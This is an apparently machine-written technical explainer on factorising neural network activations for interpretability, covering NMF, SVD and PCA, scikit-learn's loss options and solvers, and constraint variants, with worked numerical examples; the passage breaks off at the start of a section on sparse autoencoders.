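# Matrix factorisation of neural network activations with custom objectives

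## A layer's activations as a matrix to be factorised

Matrix factorisation methods summarise the activations inside a trained neural network. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that earlier layers pass on. One layer can produce a hundred thousand activations for a single photograph, far more than anyone can read. Factorisation replaces them with a few components, each a weighted group of neurons, and coefficients that give the strength of each component in each part of the input.

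A few components cannot preserve everything in the activations, so the objective determines what they should preserve. By default, standard software finds the components that rebuild the activations with the smallest squared error. A custom objective is any other criterion, such as finding the components that best account for the network's output, even if they rebuild the activations less well.

Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) factorised the activations of an image classifier in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and suggested that the objective should depend on what the reader wants to know. Three months later, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) proposed the same operation for other image networks in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, believing they were the first to do so. Researchers have since applied the method to language models as an alternative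 to the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of components, only a few of which are active on any one input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, factorisation has performed about as well as sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

### From an image to a matrix

Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, an image classifier described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2014). It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position of a grid over the image. Olah and colleagues use the name mixed4d for the layer that Szegedy and colleagues list as inception (4d). This layer has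 a grid of 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, which the network concatenates from four parallel branches of 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels. One image therefore produces 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations in this layer. Olah and colleagues picture them as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel. No activation is negative, because the layer ends in the function max(x, 0), which turns negative values into zero.

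A matrix has only two dimensions, so the cube must be flattened. The usual way is to take the 196 grid positions in some fixed order and write the 528 activations at each position as one row. This gives the activation matrix A, with 196 rows and 528 columns.

Unrolling the activations into a matrix discards their spatial arrangement. Nothing in the matrix records that row 15 lies directly below row 1 in the picture. Collins and colleagues call the flattened matrix a "bag of features", since shuffling its rows makes no difference to the components. If a component nevertheless covers one compact region, such as a dog's head, the compactness comes from the activations, not the factorisation.

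For a language model the rows are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes, and the columns are the neurons of one layer. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build such a matrix from a model's MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. (They write it on its side, with one column per token.)

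### What the two factors contain

Factorisation looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ WH

W has 196 rows and k columns, and H has k rows and 528 columns. The number k is the rank, that is, the number of components, and the user chooses it. For a position p and a channel c the approximation reads

A[p, c] ≈ W[p, 1] · H[1, c] + W[p, 2] · H[2, c] + … + W[p, k] · H[k, c].

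The letters W and H follow the documentation for *sklearn.decomposition.NMF*, a factorisation routine in the common Python library scikit-learn. Notation differs between papers, and Collins and colleagues swap the two letters.

Each row of H is a component: 528 weights, one per channel, from which a reader learns which channels fire together. Each column of W holds 196 coefficients. Folded back into the 14 × 14 grid, they make a map of where in the picture that component is active. Suppose that the first component gives weight 2 to a channel for floppy ears and weight 1 to a channel for fur. At a position where its coefficient is 3, it accounts for 6 units of activation in the ear channel and 3 in the fur channel. At a position where the coefficient is 0, it accounts for nothing. (Doubling a row of H and halving the matching column of W leaves the product as it was, so a coefficient of 3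 means little until one has looked at the weights it multiplies.)

Olah and colleagues published their code in a notebook for Lucid, their library for visualising networks. The notebook factorises the activations of mixed4d for a picture of a dog and a cat, with k = 6. W then holds 196 × 6 = 1,176 numbers and H holds 6 × 528 = 3,168. The total of 4,344 is about 4% of the original 103,488 activations. For each component, the notebook also draws an artificial image that excites that mixture of channels, so the reader can look at a picture instead of 528 weights.

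Each further component adds 724 numbers and, with a good fit, brings the product closer to A. At k = 196 the product can equal A exactly if H is a copy of A and W is the identity matrix, but this factorisation doesn't summarise A. The method is useful only at small k, where the product can't match A exactly, so it matters a good deal which errors the objective tolerates.

### Why groups of neurons

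Olah and colleagues first tried the cube's natural divisions. They looked at single cells, each of which is one detector at one position and is what they mean by a neuron. They also looked at each position with all its channels, and each channel with all its positions.

They found problems with each of these. The network detects many things at once at a single position, and a summary by position doesn't separate them. A summary by channel separates the floppy-ear detector from the rest but discards where in the picture it fired. Individual neurons keep both kinds of information, but there are tens of thousands of them, and even the hundreds of channels can overwhelm a reader. Some neurons also have no clear meaning, such as the "poly-semantic" ones Olah and colleagues mention, which respond to a mixture such as cats and cars.

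Grouping may help because activations are redundant. Many channels and positions activate together and make more sense as one unit, while others hardly fire and can be left out of an overview. In the 2018 article, a group is a combination of channels and positions, represented by a row of H and its corresponding column of W. Olah and colleagues concede that any such grouping loses information, but claim that a factorisation lets the user choose what to keep, which the natural slices do not.

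Researchers now disagree somewhat about how poorly single neurons serve as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about a hundred neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. These results weaken the argument that individual neurons are uninterpretable. They do much less to weaken the argument based on the number of neurons, since somebody still has to find and describe the hundred neurons that jointly control one behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts from the same kind of evidence about single neurons and searches for groups of them behind recurring behaviours.

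### The 2018 proposal and its three targets

Olah and colleagues make the case for custom objectives in a few sentences and a footnote of their 2018 article. They note that most factorisation libraries minimise the mean squared error between the user's matrix and its reconstruction. A user with a different objective can keep the library and alter the matrix, so that minimising squared error on the altered matrix serves that objective. This is the easier option, and Olah and colleagues use it once, to make the groups of one layer compatible with those of another. The more general option is to treat factorisation as an optimisation problem and write one's own tools, which allow "all sorts of custom factorizations".

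They name three targets for the factorisation, depending on what one wants to learn. Groups that fully describe the activations show what the network detected, groups that describe the gradient show what would change its behaviour, and groups that describe the attributions show what caused its present behaviour. They add that one can balance the three.

The gradient measures how fast a chosen output changes as each activation changes. An attribution is an estimate of how much each activation contributed to that output, and Olah and colleagues use a simple one: the activation times its gradient. Take an invented network in which the score for "Labrador retriever" depends on three neurons,

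score = 3a₁ + 0.1a₂ + 4a₃,

and a photograph that gives them the activations 2, 10 and 0.

| | Neuron 1 (floppy ear) | Neuron 2 (grass) | Neuron 3 (dog's snout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Attribution | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The Labrador score is 7. The grass neuron has the highest activation, although it contributes only 1 of the 7 points. The snout neuron has the largest gradient. It is inactive and contributes nothing here, but a visible snout would raise the score faster than anything else. The ear neuron has the highest attribution, meaning it contributes the most to the score.

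The same example shows why squared error can be the wrong measure. If one factorisation rebuilds the grass activation as 9, another rebuilds the ear activation as 1, and each gets everything else right, both have a squared error of 1. But the first mistake lowers the score by 0.1, and the second lowers it by 3.

In GoogLeNet, too, each activation has one gradient and one attribution, so the gradients and the attributions each form a 196 × 528 matrix, and either can be factorised in place of A. Unlike A, these matrices contain negative numbers, which some factorisations cannot accept. They also depend on the chosen output, so the gradient matrix for "Labrador retriever" differs from the one for "tiger cat". Collins and colleagues consider it an advantage that activations do not require this choice, because the components of the activations can pick out objects for which the network has no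 output.

Olah and colleagues demonstrated only the first target. Their published groups come from the activations, and attribution enters afterwards. Having found the six groups, the Lucid notebook multiplies each group's share of the activations by the gradient and adds up the results:

attribution of component j = sum over all p and c of W[p, j] · H[j, c] · G[p, c],

where G is the matrix of gradients. One group in the dog-and-cat picture scores +3.75 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.51 for "tiger cat". This is a different procedure from factorising the attributions. It measures how much each group matters, but the groups themselves took shape without regard to whether they mattered, and whatever influence sits in the part of A that the six groups fail to rebuild appears under none of them.

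Both the second and the third target inherit the weaknesses of gradients. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study by Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues of a network trained to play the video game CoinRun, points out that activation times gradient uses the sensitivity at the activation's present value and ignores how that sensitivity changed on the way up from zero. If a score rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 2 is zero, and so is the attribution, although switching the neuron off would lower the score by 1. The paper therefore uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from zero to the present activations. In the example, the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the full 1.

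Averaging gradients along a path gives attributions that still depend on the path chosen. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. Activation times gradient assigns 6 to each neuron, so the total is twice the score. Integrated gradients along a straight path from zero assign 3 to each. If the path instead raises the first neuron to its full value before changing the second, the first is assigned 0 and the second 6. Olah and colleagues knew of this dependence and of work suggesting that many attribution methods were unreliable. They thought attribution between adjacent layers was well founded, and in their experience attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the pixels, though they offered no measurement of this.

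Some researchers have nonetheless used the third target. Hilton and colleagues factorised attributions directly, and *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) presents a method that uses sparse autoencoders, rather than matrix factorisation, to break down hidden neurons' contributions to the output.

### One image or many

Every factorisation in the 2018 article covers a single image. Olah and colleagues say that reusing the groups on another image would not be effective, so each image requires its own. For example, in a photograph of a yellow Labrador, a channel for floppy ears and a channel for yellow fur may fire together over the dog's head only because this dog is yellow, and a component will then combine them. In photographs of black Labradors, the ear channel would fire without the fur channel, but a factorisation of one image does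 not include those photographs.

The alternative is to stack the matrices of many images. With n images, A has 196n rows and still 528 columns. W grows with the number of images, while H keeps its k rows, and all the images share the same components. The maps for different images therefore correspond, so a component that covers the head in one image can also cover it in another. Collins and colleagues stack images this way, and one of their experiments uses sets of 5 to 41 images of a common subject. Hilton and colleagues stacked a few thousand frames from CoinRun.

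Because the same k components must serve the whole collection, patterns that are rare in it have little influence on them. Hilton and colleagues found that in frames where something unusual drove the network to extreme outputs, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside all their components. They suggest this may be because the factorisation weighted every frame equally. Someone looking for failures would want to understand these frames in particular.

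Components learned from one set of images can also describe new images. *CRAFT* (2022), a method for explaining image classifiers, factorises the activations of many image crops, with one row of A per crop, to obtain a set of components H. For a new image, the user keeps H fixed and solves only for the non-negative coefficients whose product with H is closest to the new activations. This is a much smaller problem than a new factorisation, and it makes the new image directly comparable with the old ones, but it cannot add a component for something the original crops did not contain.

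## Squared reconstruction error, the default in standard libraries

Because k is small, WH cannot equal A, and a factorisation routine needs some way to rank imperfect products. Standard libraries rank them by squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of WH:

‖A − WH‖² = sum over all p and c of (A[p, c] − (WH)[p, c])²

The squared reconstruction error is the squared Frobenius norm of A − WH, the sum of its squared entries. By default, scikit-learn's *NMF* minimises half this sum, which does not change the solution, then reports the square root of the full sum. A fit with a squared error of 8 therefore has an objective value of 4 and a reported error of 2.83. Errors from different papers are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

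### The best fit without constraints

If W and H may contain numbers of either sign, the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best possible fit directly. It writes A as a sum of simple terms:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v has one entry per neuron, and each u has one entry per row of A. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The σ's, called singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest. The truncated SVD keeps only the first k terms. In A ≈ WH, the v's become the rows of H, and each u, multiplied by its σ, becomes a column of W.

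By the Eckart–Young theorem, no product of rank k has a lower squared error than the truncated SVD, whose error is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. Suppose the k directions in H are fixed. The best W then projects each row of A perpendicularly onto the space they span. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of each row is the squared length of its projection plus its squared error. The total squared length of the rows doesn't depend on H, so minimising the error means maximising the total squared length of the projections. The direction v₁ captures more squared length than any other single direction, namely σ₁², and v₂ captures the most of what remains. The harder part of the theorem is that choosing directions one at a time in this way captures as much squared length as choosing all k together.

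A matrix with two image positions and two neurons is enough to follow the arithmetic:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 3 |

Its singular values are 4 and 2. The first term of the SVD is a matrix with 2 in every entry. The second adds 1 to both entries on the diagonal and subtracts 1 from the other two. With k = 1, only the first term is kept, so every entry is off by 1 and the squared error is 4, the square of the omitted singular value.

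Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same calculation after centring, that is, after subtracting each neuron's average from its column. In the example both averages are 2. Centring leaves 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second, and a single component with weights (1, −1) rebuilds these exactly. So the first component of the plain SVD is "both neurons together", and the first component of PCA is "neuron 1 rather than neuron 2". (PCA also has to store the averages, so its perfect score with one component is a little flattering.)

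Centring matters for image classifiers like GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative. Without it, the leading component of the activation matrix never mixes positive and negative values and often resembles the average activation pattern, which may be of little interest. scikit-learn's *TruncatedSVD* does not centre the matrix, so it can efficiently handle matrices made up mostly of zeros. The library's PCA routine centres each column but does not rescale it, according to scikit-learn's *Decomposing signals in components (matrix factorization problems)*, so a neuron with a wide range of activations still counts for more than one with a narrow range.

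### Multiplicative updates

Collins and colleagues write PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) as minimising the same squared error under different constraints. NMF requires the entries of W and H to be non-negative, so components can add but not cancel. This constraint also rules out the SVD as a solution, since every term after the first typically contains negative numbers. NMF routines therefore start from a guess and improve it step by step instead of using a formula.

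A popular way to do so comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. They alternate between two updates:

H ← H × (WᵀA) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (AHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The products inside the brackets are ordinary matrix products, while the multiplication and division outside them work entry by entry. (Lee and Seung put one example in each column of the data, so their W holds what scikit-learn calls H.) For an entry of H, which links a component to a neuron, the numerator measures how strongly the neuron's real activations align with the component's coefficients, and the denominator measures the same for the reconstructed activations. If the current product overstates the connection, the ratio is below 1 and the weight shrinks. If WH already equals A, every ratio is 1 and the factors stay the same. No entry can become negative, because the updates only multiply non-negative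 numbers.

Take the 2 × 2 matrix above with k = 2, which compresses nothing but keeps the numbers small. Start with W = [2, 1; 1, 2] (the semicolon separates the rows) and with every entry of H equal to 1. The product WH then has 3 everywhere, and the squared error is 8. The update of H runs as follows:

- WᵀA = [7, 5; 5, 7]
- WᵀWH = [9, 9; 9, 9]
- new H = [7/9, 5/9; 5/9, 7/9], or about [0.78, 0.56; 0.56, 0.78]

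The new product is [2.11, 1.89; 1.89, 2.11], and the squared error has dropped from 8 to 3.16. Updating W in the same way brings the error to 3.00. Progress has already slowed a lot, though an exact factorisation exists.

Lee and Seung derive the rule from gradient descent, which changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. For H this means subtracting a small multiple of WᵀWH − WᵀA. They replace the small multiple with a separate step size for each entry, H/(WᵀWH), which turns the subtraction into the multiplication above. These steps can be large, so it isn't obvious that they avoid overshooting.

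Lee and Seung use a substitute function to prove that the multiplicative updates never increase the error. With W fixed, the error is a convex quadratic function of the entries of H, but its minimum is awkward to find under the sign constraint because the entries interact. The substitute is another convex quadratic that equals the error at the current H, is at least as large everywhere else, and has no interactions between entries. One can therefore minimise it separately for each entry, which gives exactly the multiplicative update. The error at the new H is at most the substitute's value there, which is at most the substitute's value at the old H, where it equals the error.

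### Coordinate descent

scikit-learn's default solver does something more direct. It takes one entry of W, holds everything else still, and moves that entry to its best value. Let r be row p of A minus the contributions of all components except j, and let h be row j of H. Then the best non-negative coefficient is

W[p, j] = max(0, (r · h) / (h · h)),

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. The solver sweeps through W, then through H, and repeats. In the documentation of the function that underlies the NMF class, scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.non_negative_factorization*, this method has the name Fast Hierarchical Alternating Least Squares.

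With the same starting values as before, if component 1 has weight h on neuron 1, the two errors for that neuron are 2 − 2h and −1 − h. The sum of their squares is smallest at h = 0.6. Coordinate descent sets the weight to 0.6 in one step, whereas the multiplicative update moved it from 1 to 0.78. Coordinate descent can also set an entry to exactly zero and raise it again in a later sweep.

Multiplicative updates cannot change an entry that is already zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Collins and colleagues still chose them because they consist almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. With k = 5, their implementation handled over 6,000 images at once on a single graphics card, in less than a millisecond per image.

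### Where the solvers stop

Neither method is guaranteed to find the best factorisation. Lee and Seung explain that the squared error is convex in W alone and in H alone but not in both together. A convex function has no local minimum higher than its global minimum, and its value halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. For example, suppose A, W and H are single numbers and A is 1. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give an error of zero, but the pair halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), gives a product of 1.5625 and so an error of 0.32. The unconstrained problem is also non-convex, but the SVD still finds its best solution, whereas there is no such general shortcut for the problem with the sign constraint.

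Lee and Seung describe the result of their updates as at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it, but their theorem is slightly weaker. It shows that the error never rises and stops falling only at a stationary point, where the slope is zero but the error need not be at a minimum. For example, if neuron 1 has activation 2 on one image, neuron 2 has activation 1 on another, all other activations are zero, and k = 1, the best component consists of neuron 1 alone and leaves an error of 1. If the component starts on neuron 2 alone, both solvers stay there with an error of 4, and the fit appears to have converged even though it misses the stronger neuron. Raising the weight on neuron 1 and the coefficient for its image together would lower the error, but changing one number at a time doesn't.

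The choice of starting point is therefore part of the method. If k is no larger than either dimension of the matrix, scikit-learn builds its default start from the SVD; otherwise it uses random non-negative numbers. The leading SVD term has no mixed signs and can be used unchanged. For each later term, the routine splits the singular vectors u and v into their positive and negative parts, keeps whichever pair is larger, and drops the minus signs. It then replaces the remaining zeros with the average of A, which prevents the trap described in the previous paragraph. Repeated fits from the SVD start will give nearly the same components because they all begin in the same place, so their agreement is not evidence that the data determine the components uniquely. Comparing fits from several random starts is a better check of that.

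By default, scikit-learn runs the factorisation for at most 200 rounds with a tolerance of 0.0001. The multiplicative solver, in *sklearn/decomposition/_nmf.py*, checks its error every ten rounds and stops when the improvement since the last check is below a ten-thousandth of the starting error. It therefore stops when progress is slow, even if a much better factorisation exists elsewhere.

Fitting new images to existing components is easier because H is fixed and only W has to be solved for, as in CRAFT. The squared error is then convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

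### The objective in scikit-learn

The library can also add penalties to the squared error. Let n be the number of rows of A and m the number of columns, and write α_W, α_H and ρ for the parameters `alpha_W`, `alpha_H` and `l1_ratio`. The full objective in the documentation of scikit-learn is then

L(W, H) = ½‖A − WH‖²
 + α_W · ρ · m · (sum of |W|) + α_H · ρ · n · (sum of |H|)
 + ½ · α_W · (1 − ρ) · m · (sum of W²) + ½ · α_H · (1 − ρ) · n · (sum of H²)

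The sums run over all entries of the matrix. The penalties on absolute values, known as L1 penalties, push small entries all the way to zero, so that each position uses fewer components or each component fewer neurons. The penalties on squares, known as L2 penalties, mostly shrink large entries. Their effect is easy to see in the coordinate descent formula, which becomes

W[p, j] = max(0, (r · h − λ₁) / (h · h + λ₂)),

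with λ₁ = α_W · ρ · m and λ₂ = α_W · (1 − ρ) · m. The L1 penalty subtracts a constant, so any coefficient whose component fits the row too weakly becomes exactly zero. The L2 penalty enlarges the divisor, which makes coefficients smaller but rarely zero.

The squared error adds up n × m entries, while W has only n × k and H only k × m, so the factors m and n make all the terms grow at the same rate when the matrix gets larger. They also make the penalty weights larger than the settings. For example, the mixed4d matrix of a single image has 528 columns, so `alpha_W=0.01` and `l1_ratio=1` give λ₁ = 5.28 for W.

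By default α_W is zero and α_H copies α_W, so there are no penalties. Someone who sets `alpha_W` to get sparse maps will therefore penalise the components too. Setting α_H to zero doesn't solve the problem, because one could then divide W by 1,000 and multiply H by 1,000, which would leave the product unchanged and nearly remove the penalty. A penalty on one factor has a reliable effect only if something limits the size of the other.

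### Three losses for single entries

The library also offers alternatives to squared error through a parameter called `beta_loss`. It accepts the names `frobenius`, `kullback-leibler` and `itakura-saito`, or a number β, for which those names stand as 2, 1 and 0. The general formula for the cost of rebuilding an activation x as y is

d(x, y) = (x^β + (β − 1)y^β − βxy^(β−1)) / (β(β − 1)).

At β = 2, the formula gives half the squared difference. At β = 1 and β = 0 it would divide by zero, so the library uses its limits, which are the other two named losses. The default solver handles only squared error, so any other loss requires the multiplicative update solver.

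Suppose WH falls 10% short of an activation of 100 and 10% short of an activation of 1. The table leaves out the factor of one half and uses natural logarithms.

| Loss | Cost of rebuilding x as y | 100 rebuilt as 90 | 1 rebuilt as 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | 100 | 0.01 |
| Entrywise KL | x log(x/y) − x + y | 0.54 | 0.0054 |
| Itakura–Saito | x/y − log(x/y) − 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |

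The squared error for the large activation is 10,000 times that for the small one. For entrywise KL the ratio is 100, and for Itakura–Saito it is 1. In general, multiplying x and y by the same number s multiplies the loss by s^β, so β sets how much the size of an activation matters. Entrywise KL and Itakura–Saito are also asymmetric: rebuilding 100 as 110 gives a loss of 0.47 for KL and 0.0044 for Itakura–Saito, somewhat less than rebuilding it as 90.

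Each loss corresponds to a type of noise. If A were WH plus Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere, minimising squared error would give the most likely W and H. The same holds for entrywise KL with Poisson noise, whose variance equals its mean, and for Itakura–Saito with gamma-distributed noise that multiplies the true value, so that a typical error is a fixed percentage. The Poisson model is a good choice for data from an instrument that counts photons. There is no comparable reason to choose a noise model for activations, because a trained classifier run twice on the same image returns the same numbers apart from rounding. The difference between A and WH comes from having too few components, so the noise models are useful here mainly for remembering which errors each loss tolerates.

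Itakura–Saito is unusable in practice for activations from image classifiers, although it might look like the fairest of the three. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, fills the matrix with exact zeros, and at x = 0 the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for any positive y. If the matrix contains a zero and β is 0 or less, scikit-learn stops with an error. The workarounds given in the error message are to add small values to the data or choose a positive β.

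Both remedies have drawbacks. If one adds 0.000001 to every activation and WH rebuilds a silent neuron as 0.001, the Itakura–Saito loss is 5.9, about a thousand times the loss for rebuilding 100 as 90. The factorisation would then mostly describe tiny deviations from silence, and the loss for each would depend on the arbitrary constant. A positive β keeps the loss finite, but with β = 0.5 the loss for rebuilding 0 as 0.001 is still 0.063, slightly more than the 0.056 for rebuilding 100 as 90. Fits with β other than 1 or 2 are also significantly slower, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

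Entrywise KL allows zeros in the data, and reconstructing 0 as y adds y to the loss. Reconstructing 0 as 0.1 therefore adds 0.1, while reconstructing 1 as 0.9 adds 0.0054. Compared with squared error, KL more strongly discourages components from contributing where the activations were zero. This assumes that zeros are real observations. The answer given in *Does NMF optimise over observed values* (2016), an exchange on the project's mailing list, was that NMF counts them as zeros and does not skip them as missing values. That is right for ReLU activations, since zero is the neuron's actual output.

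### What squared error assumes about the network

Under squared error, the same percentage error counts more on neurons with larger activations, in proportion to the square of their size. That size is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activations ten times as large but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The same percentage error on that neuron then counts 100 times as much, so when k is small, two networks that compute the same function can give different components.

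The same holds for examples. If one image produces activations three times as strong as another's, the same percentage error on it counts nine times as much. Errors also add up over rows, so a pattern that appears in 100 rows contributes as much to the total as one that appears in a single row at ten times the strength.

Squared error also treats errors in every direction of activation space equally, although their effects on the next layer can differ. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer computes a₁ − a₂. If both reconstructed activations are too high by 1, the squared error is 2, but the errors cancel and the neuron computes the right value. If a₁ is too high by 1 and a₂ is too low by 1, the squared error is still 2, but the neuron's value is off by 2.

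One argument for the default is that a small enough squared error guarantees a small error in any weighted sum of the activations that the next layer takes. The error in that sum can't exceed the length of the error vector times the length of the weight vector. This guarantee is strongest when WH is very close to A. With only a handful of components, the remaining error is usually large, and its effect on the network depends on its direction, which squared error doesn't measure.

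A user who knows that some neurons matter more may want to pass weights or a custom loss to the library, but the current routine has no parameter for either. It accepts an argument called `y`, the usual place for labels in scikit-learn, but ignores it. When Weber (2018), in *Handle uncertainties in NMF*, asked the mailing list for a way to divide each error by an uncertainty, Gaël Varoquaux suggested dividing the data beforehand and multiplying H by the uncertainties afterwards. This works if each column has a single uncertainty, but not if every entry has its own, because H has no separate row for each example, so multiplying it can't undo the division.

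With a different `beta_loss`, the objective still doesn't involve the network. The `kullback-leibler` option compares entries of A with entries of WH, whereas researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare a language model's predicted probabilities before and after some change. Lee and Seung note that their version, which the library uses, reduces to the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence only when the entries of each matrix sum to 1. The entries of a raw activation matrix generally don't sum to 1.

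In the invented Labrador network, rebuilding the ear activation of 2 as 1 did far more harm than rebuilding the grass activation of 10 as 9, at the same squared error. Entrywise KL is higher for the ear mistake (0.39) than for the grass mistake (0.05), but only because the ear mistake is a larger fraction of a smaller activation. If the grass neuron's weight in the score were 100 instead of 0.1, the grass mistake would lower the score by 100, and its entrywise KL would still be 0.05. Measuring the change in the predictions, called the output divergence, requires running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations, which scikit-learn can't do because it receives only the matrix.

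## Constraints on the factors: PCA, non-negative, semi-non-negative and sparse factorisation

Changing the loss is one way to change the components. Another is to keep squared error and restrict the numbers that W and H may contain. Such a restriction can settle which components come out even when it makes no difference to the error. Take three image positions and three neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
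|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so two components are enough to rebuild the matrix exactly. The best NMF with k = 2 has the components (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Position 1 contains only the first component, position 2 contains only the second, and position 3 contains both, each with weight 1.

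The SVD without centring gives the directions (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1), written here before scaling to unit length, with singular values 3 and 1. Position 1 is half the first direction plus half the second, position 2 is half the first minus half the second, and position 3 is the first alone. The squared error is again zero. With centring, the two directions account for the same variance, so PCA could return any perpendicular pair in the same plane.

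The component (1, 0, −1) is hard to interpret because it doesn't resemble the activations at any position, none of which are negative. At position 1, neuron 3 has zero activation because the first component adds 0.5 and the second subtracts it. At position 2, the second component has a negative coefficient, so it raises neuron 3 and cancels the first component's contribution to neuron 1. A reader can't tell what the second component does at a position without knowing the sign of its coefficient and what the first component adds. Collins and colleagues say this kind of cancellation makes PCA's factors difficult to interpret one at a time. In NMF nothing cancels, so a component's contribution to a neuron is never larger than the reconstructed activation.

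This doesn't make the NMF components the true ones. If a neuron in the next layer computes neuron 1 minus neuron 3, it responds to exactly the direction (1, 0, −1), which is not one of the NMF components. Squared error is the same for both factorisations because it depends only on the product WH. For any invertible k × k matrix R, replacing H with RH and W with WR⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. Here R = [1, 1; 1, −1] turns the two NMF components into the two SVD directions.

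In the example, non-negativity rules out every such replacement except reordering and rescaling the two parts. This works because positions 1 and 2 each contain only one part. Real activations may not include rows like these.

### The constraints compared

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) express k-means, PCA, NMF and the sparse autoencoder as minimising ‖A − WH‖² under different constraints. The same formula covers the other methods in this table.

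| Method | Coefficients W | Components H |
|---|---|---|
| PCA (on centred A) | either sign | perpendicular, unit length |
| k-means | one 1 per row, otherwise 0 | either sign |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | non-negative | either sign |
| Convex-NMF | non-negative | non-negative mixtures of the rows of A |
| Sparse dictionary learning | either sign, few non-zero per row | either sign, usually unit length |
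| Sparse autoencoder | computed by an encoder, few non-zero per row, usually non-negative | either sign, often unit length |

k-means sorts the rows into k clusters and describes each row by the average of its cluster, the centroid. On the three-row matrix with k = 2, two of the positions must share a centroid, and the squared error is 1. Any two rows are equally far apart, so all three ways of pairing them are equally good. k-means has no means of expressing that position 3 contains both patterns. On the other hand, its components are averages of activations that the network really produced, which nothing guarantees for PCA.

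NMF becomes a form of clustering if the columns of W must also be perpendicular. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if no row has a positive entry in both, so each row can use only one component. Fel and colleagues instead require the components to be perpendicular. But this groups the neurons rather than the rows, because perpendicular non-negative components have no neurons in common, and a row can still mix several components.

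*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives semi-NMF from k-means. It writes k-means as a factorisation whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, then allows any non-negative coefficient. A row can then combine several centroids with different weights, and the components can have entries of either sign.

On the three-row matrix, the NMF solution is also valid for semi-NMF, but so are the components (0, 2, 2) and (1, 0, −1). Their coefficients are 0.5 and 1 at position 1, 0.5 and 0 at position 2, and 1 and 1 at position 3. These are all non-negative and reconstruct the matrix exactly. The second component is the awkward one from the SVD, but it is somewhat easier to interpret here because it can be present or absent but not reversed.

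Convex-NMF, from the same paper, keeps the non-negative coefficients and also requires each component to be a non-negative mixture of rows of A. In the example, this constraint excludes (1, 0, −1) and recovers the two parts. Unlike NMF, Convex-NMF can also do this on data with negative entries.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the differences with seven data points of five measurements each, factorised at k = 2. The SVD and semi-NMF have almost the same residual, 0.27940 and 0.27944. The first component is (−0.41, 0.35, 0.66, −0.28, −0.43) for the SVD and (0.05, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30, −0.51) for semi-NMF. Convex-NMF fits a little worse, with a residual of 0.30877, but its components are much closer to the k-means centroids, at a distance of 0.08 compared with 0.53 for semi-NMF.

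Sparse dictionary learning limits the number of components each row may use. There are often more components than neurons, so the problem would be trivial if each row could use all of them. K-SVD, a classical algorithm of this type, alternates between choosing a few components for each row and improving the components.

Sparsity and non-negativity can favour different factorisations. Suppose we factorise the three-row matrix with three components but allow each row to use only one. The exact solution gives position 3 its own component, (1, 2, 1), and the factorisation no longer shows that this component is the sum of the other two. An L1 penalty also favours this solution. With components of unit length, rebuilding position 3 from the two parts takes coefficients that add up to 2.83, while using its own component takes a coefficient of only 2.45. A sparse component may therefore represent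 a frequent combination of patterns.

### What a trained encoder changes

In NMF and in sparse dictionary learning, the coefficients of an input are the solution of an optimisation problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes them with a formula, usually

W = ReLU(AE + b),

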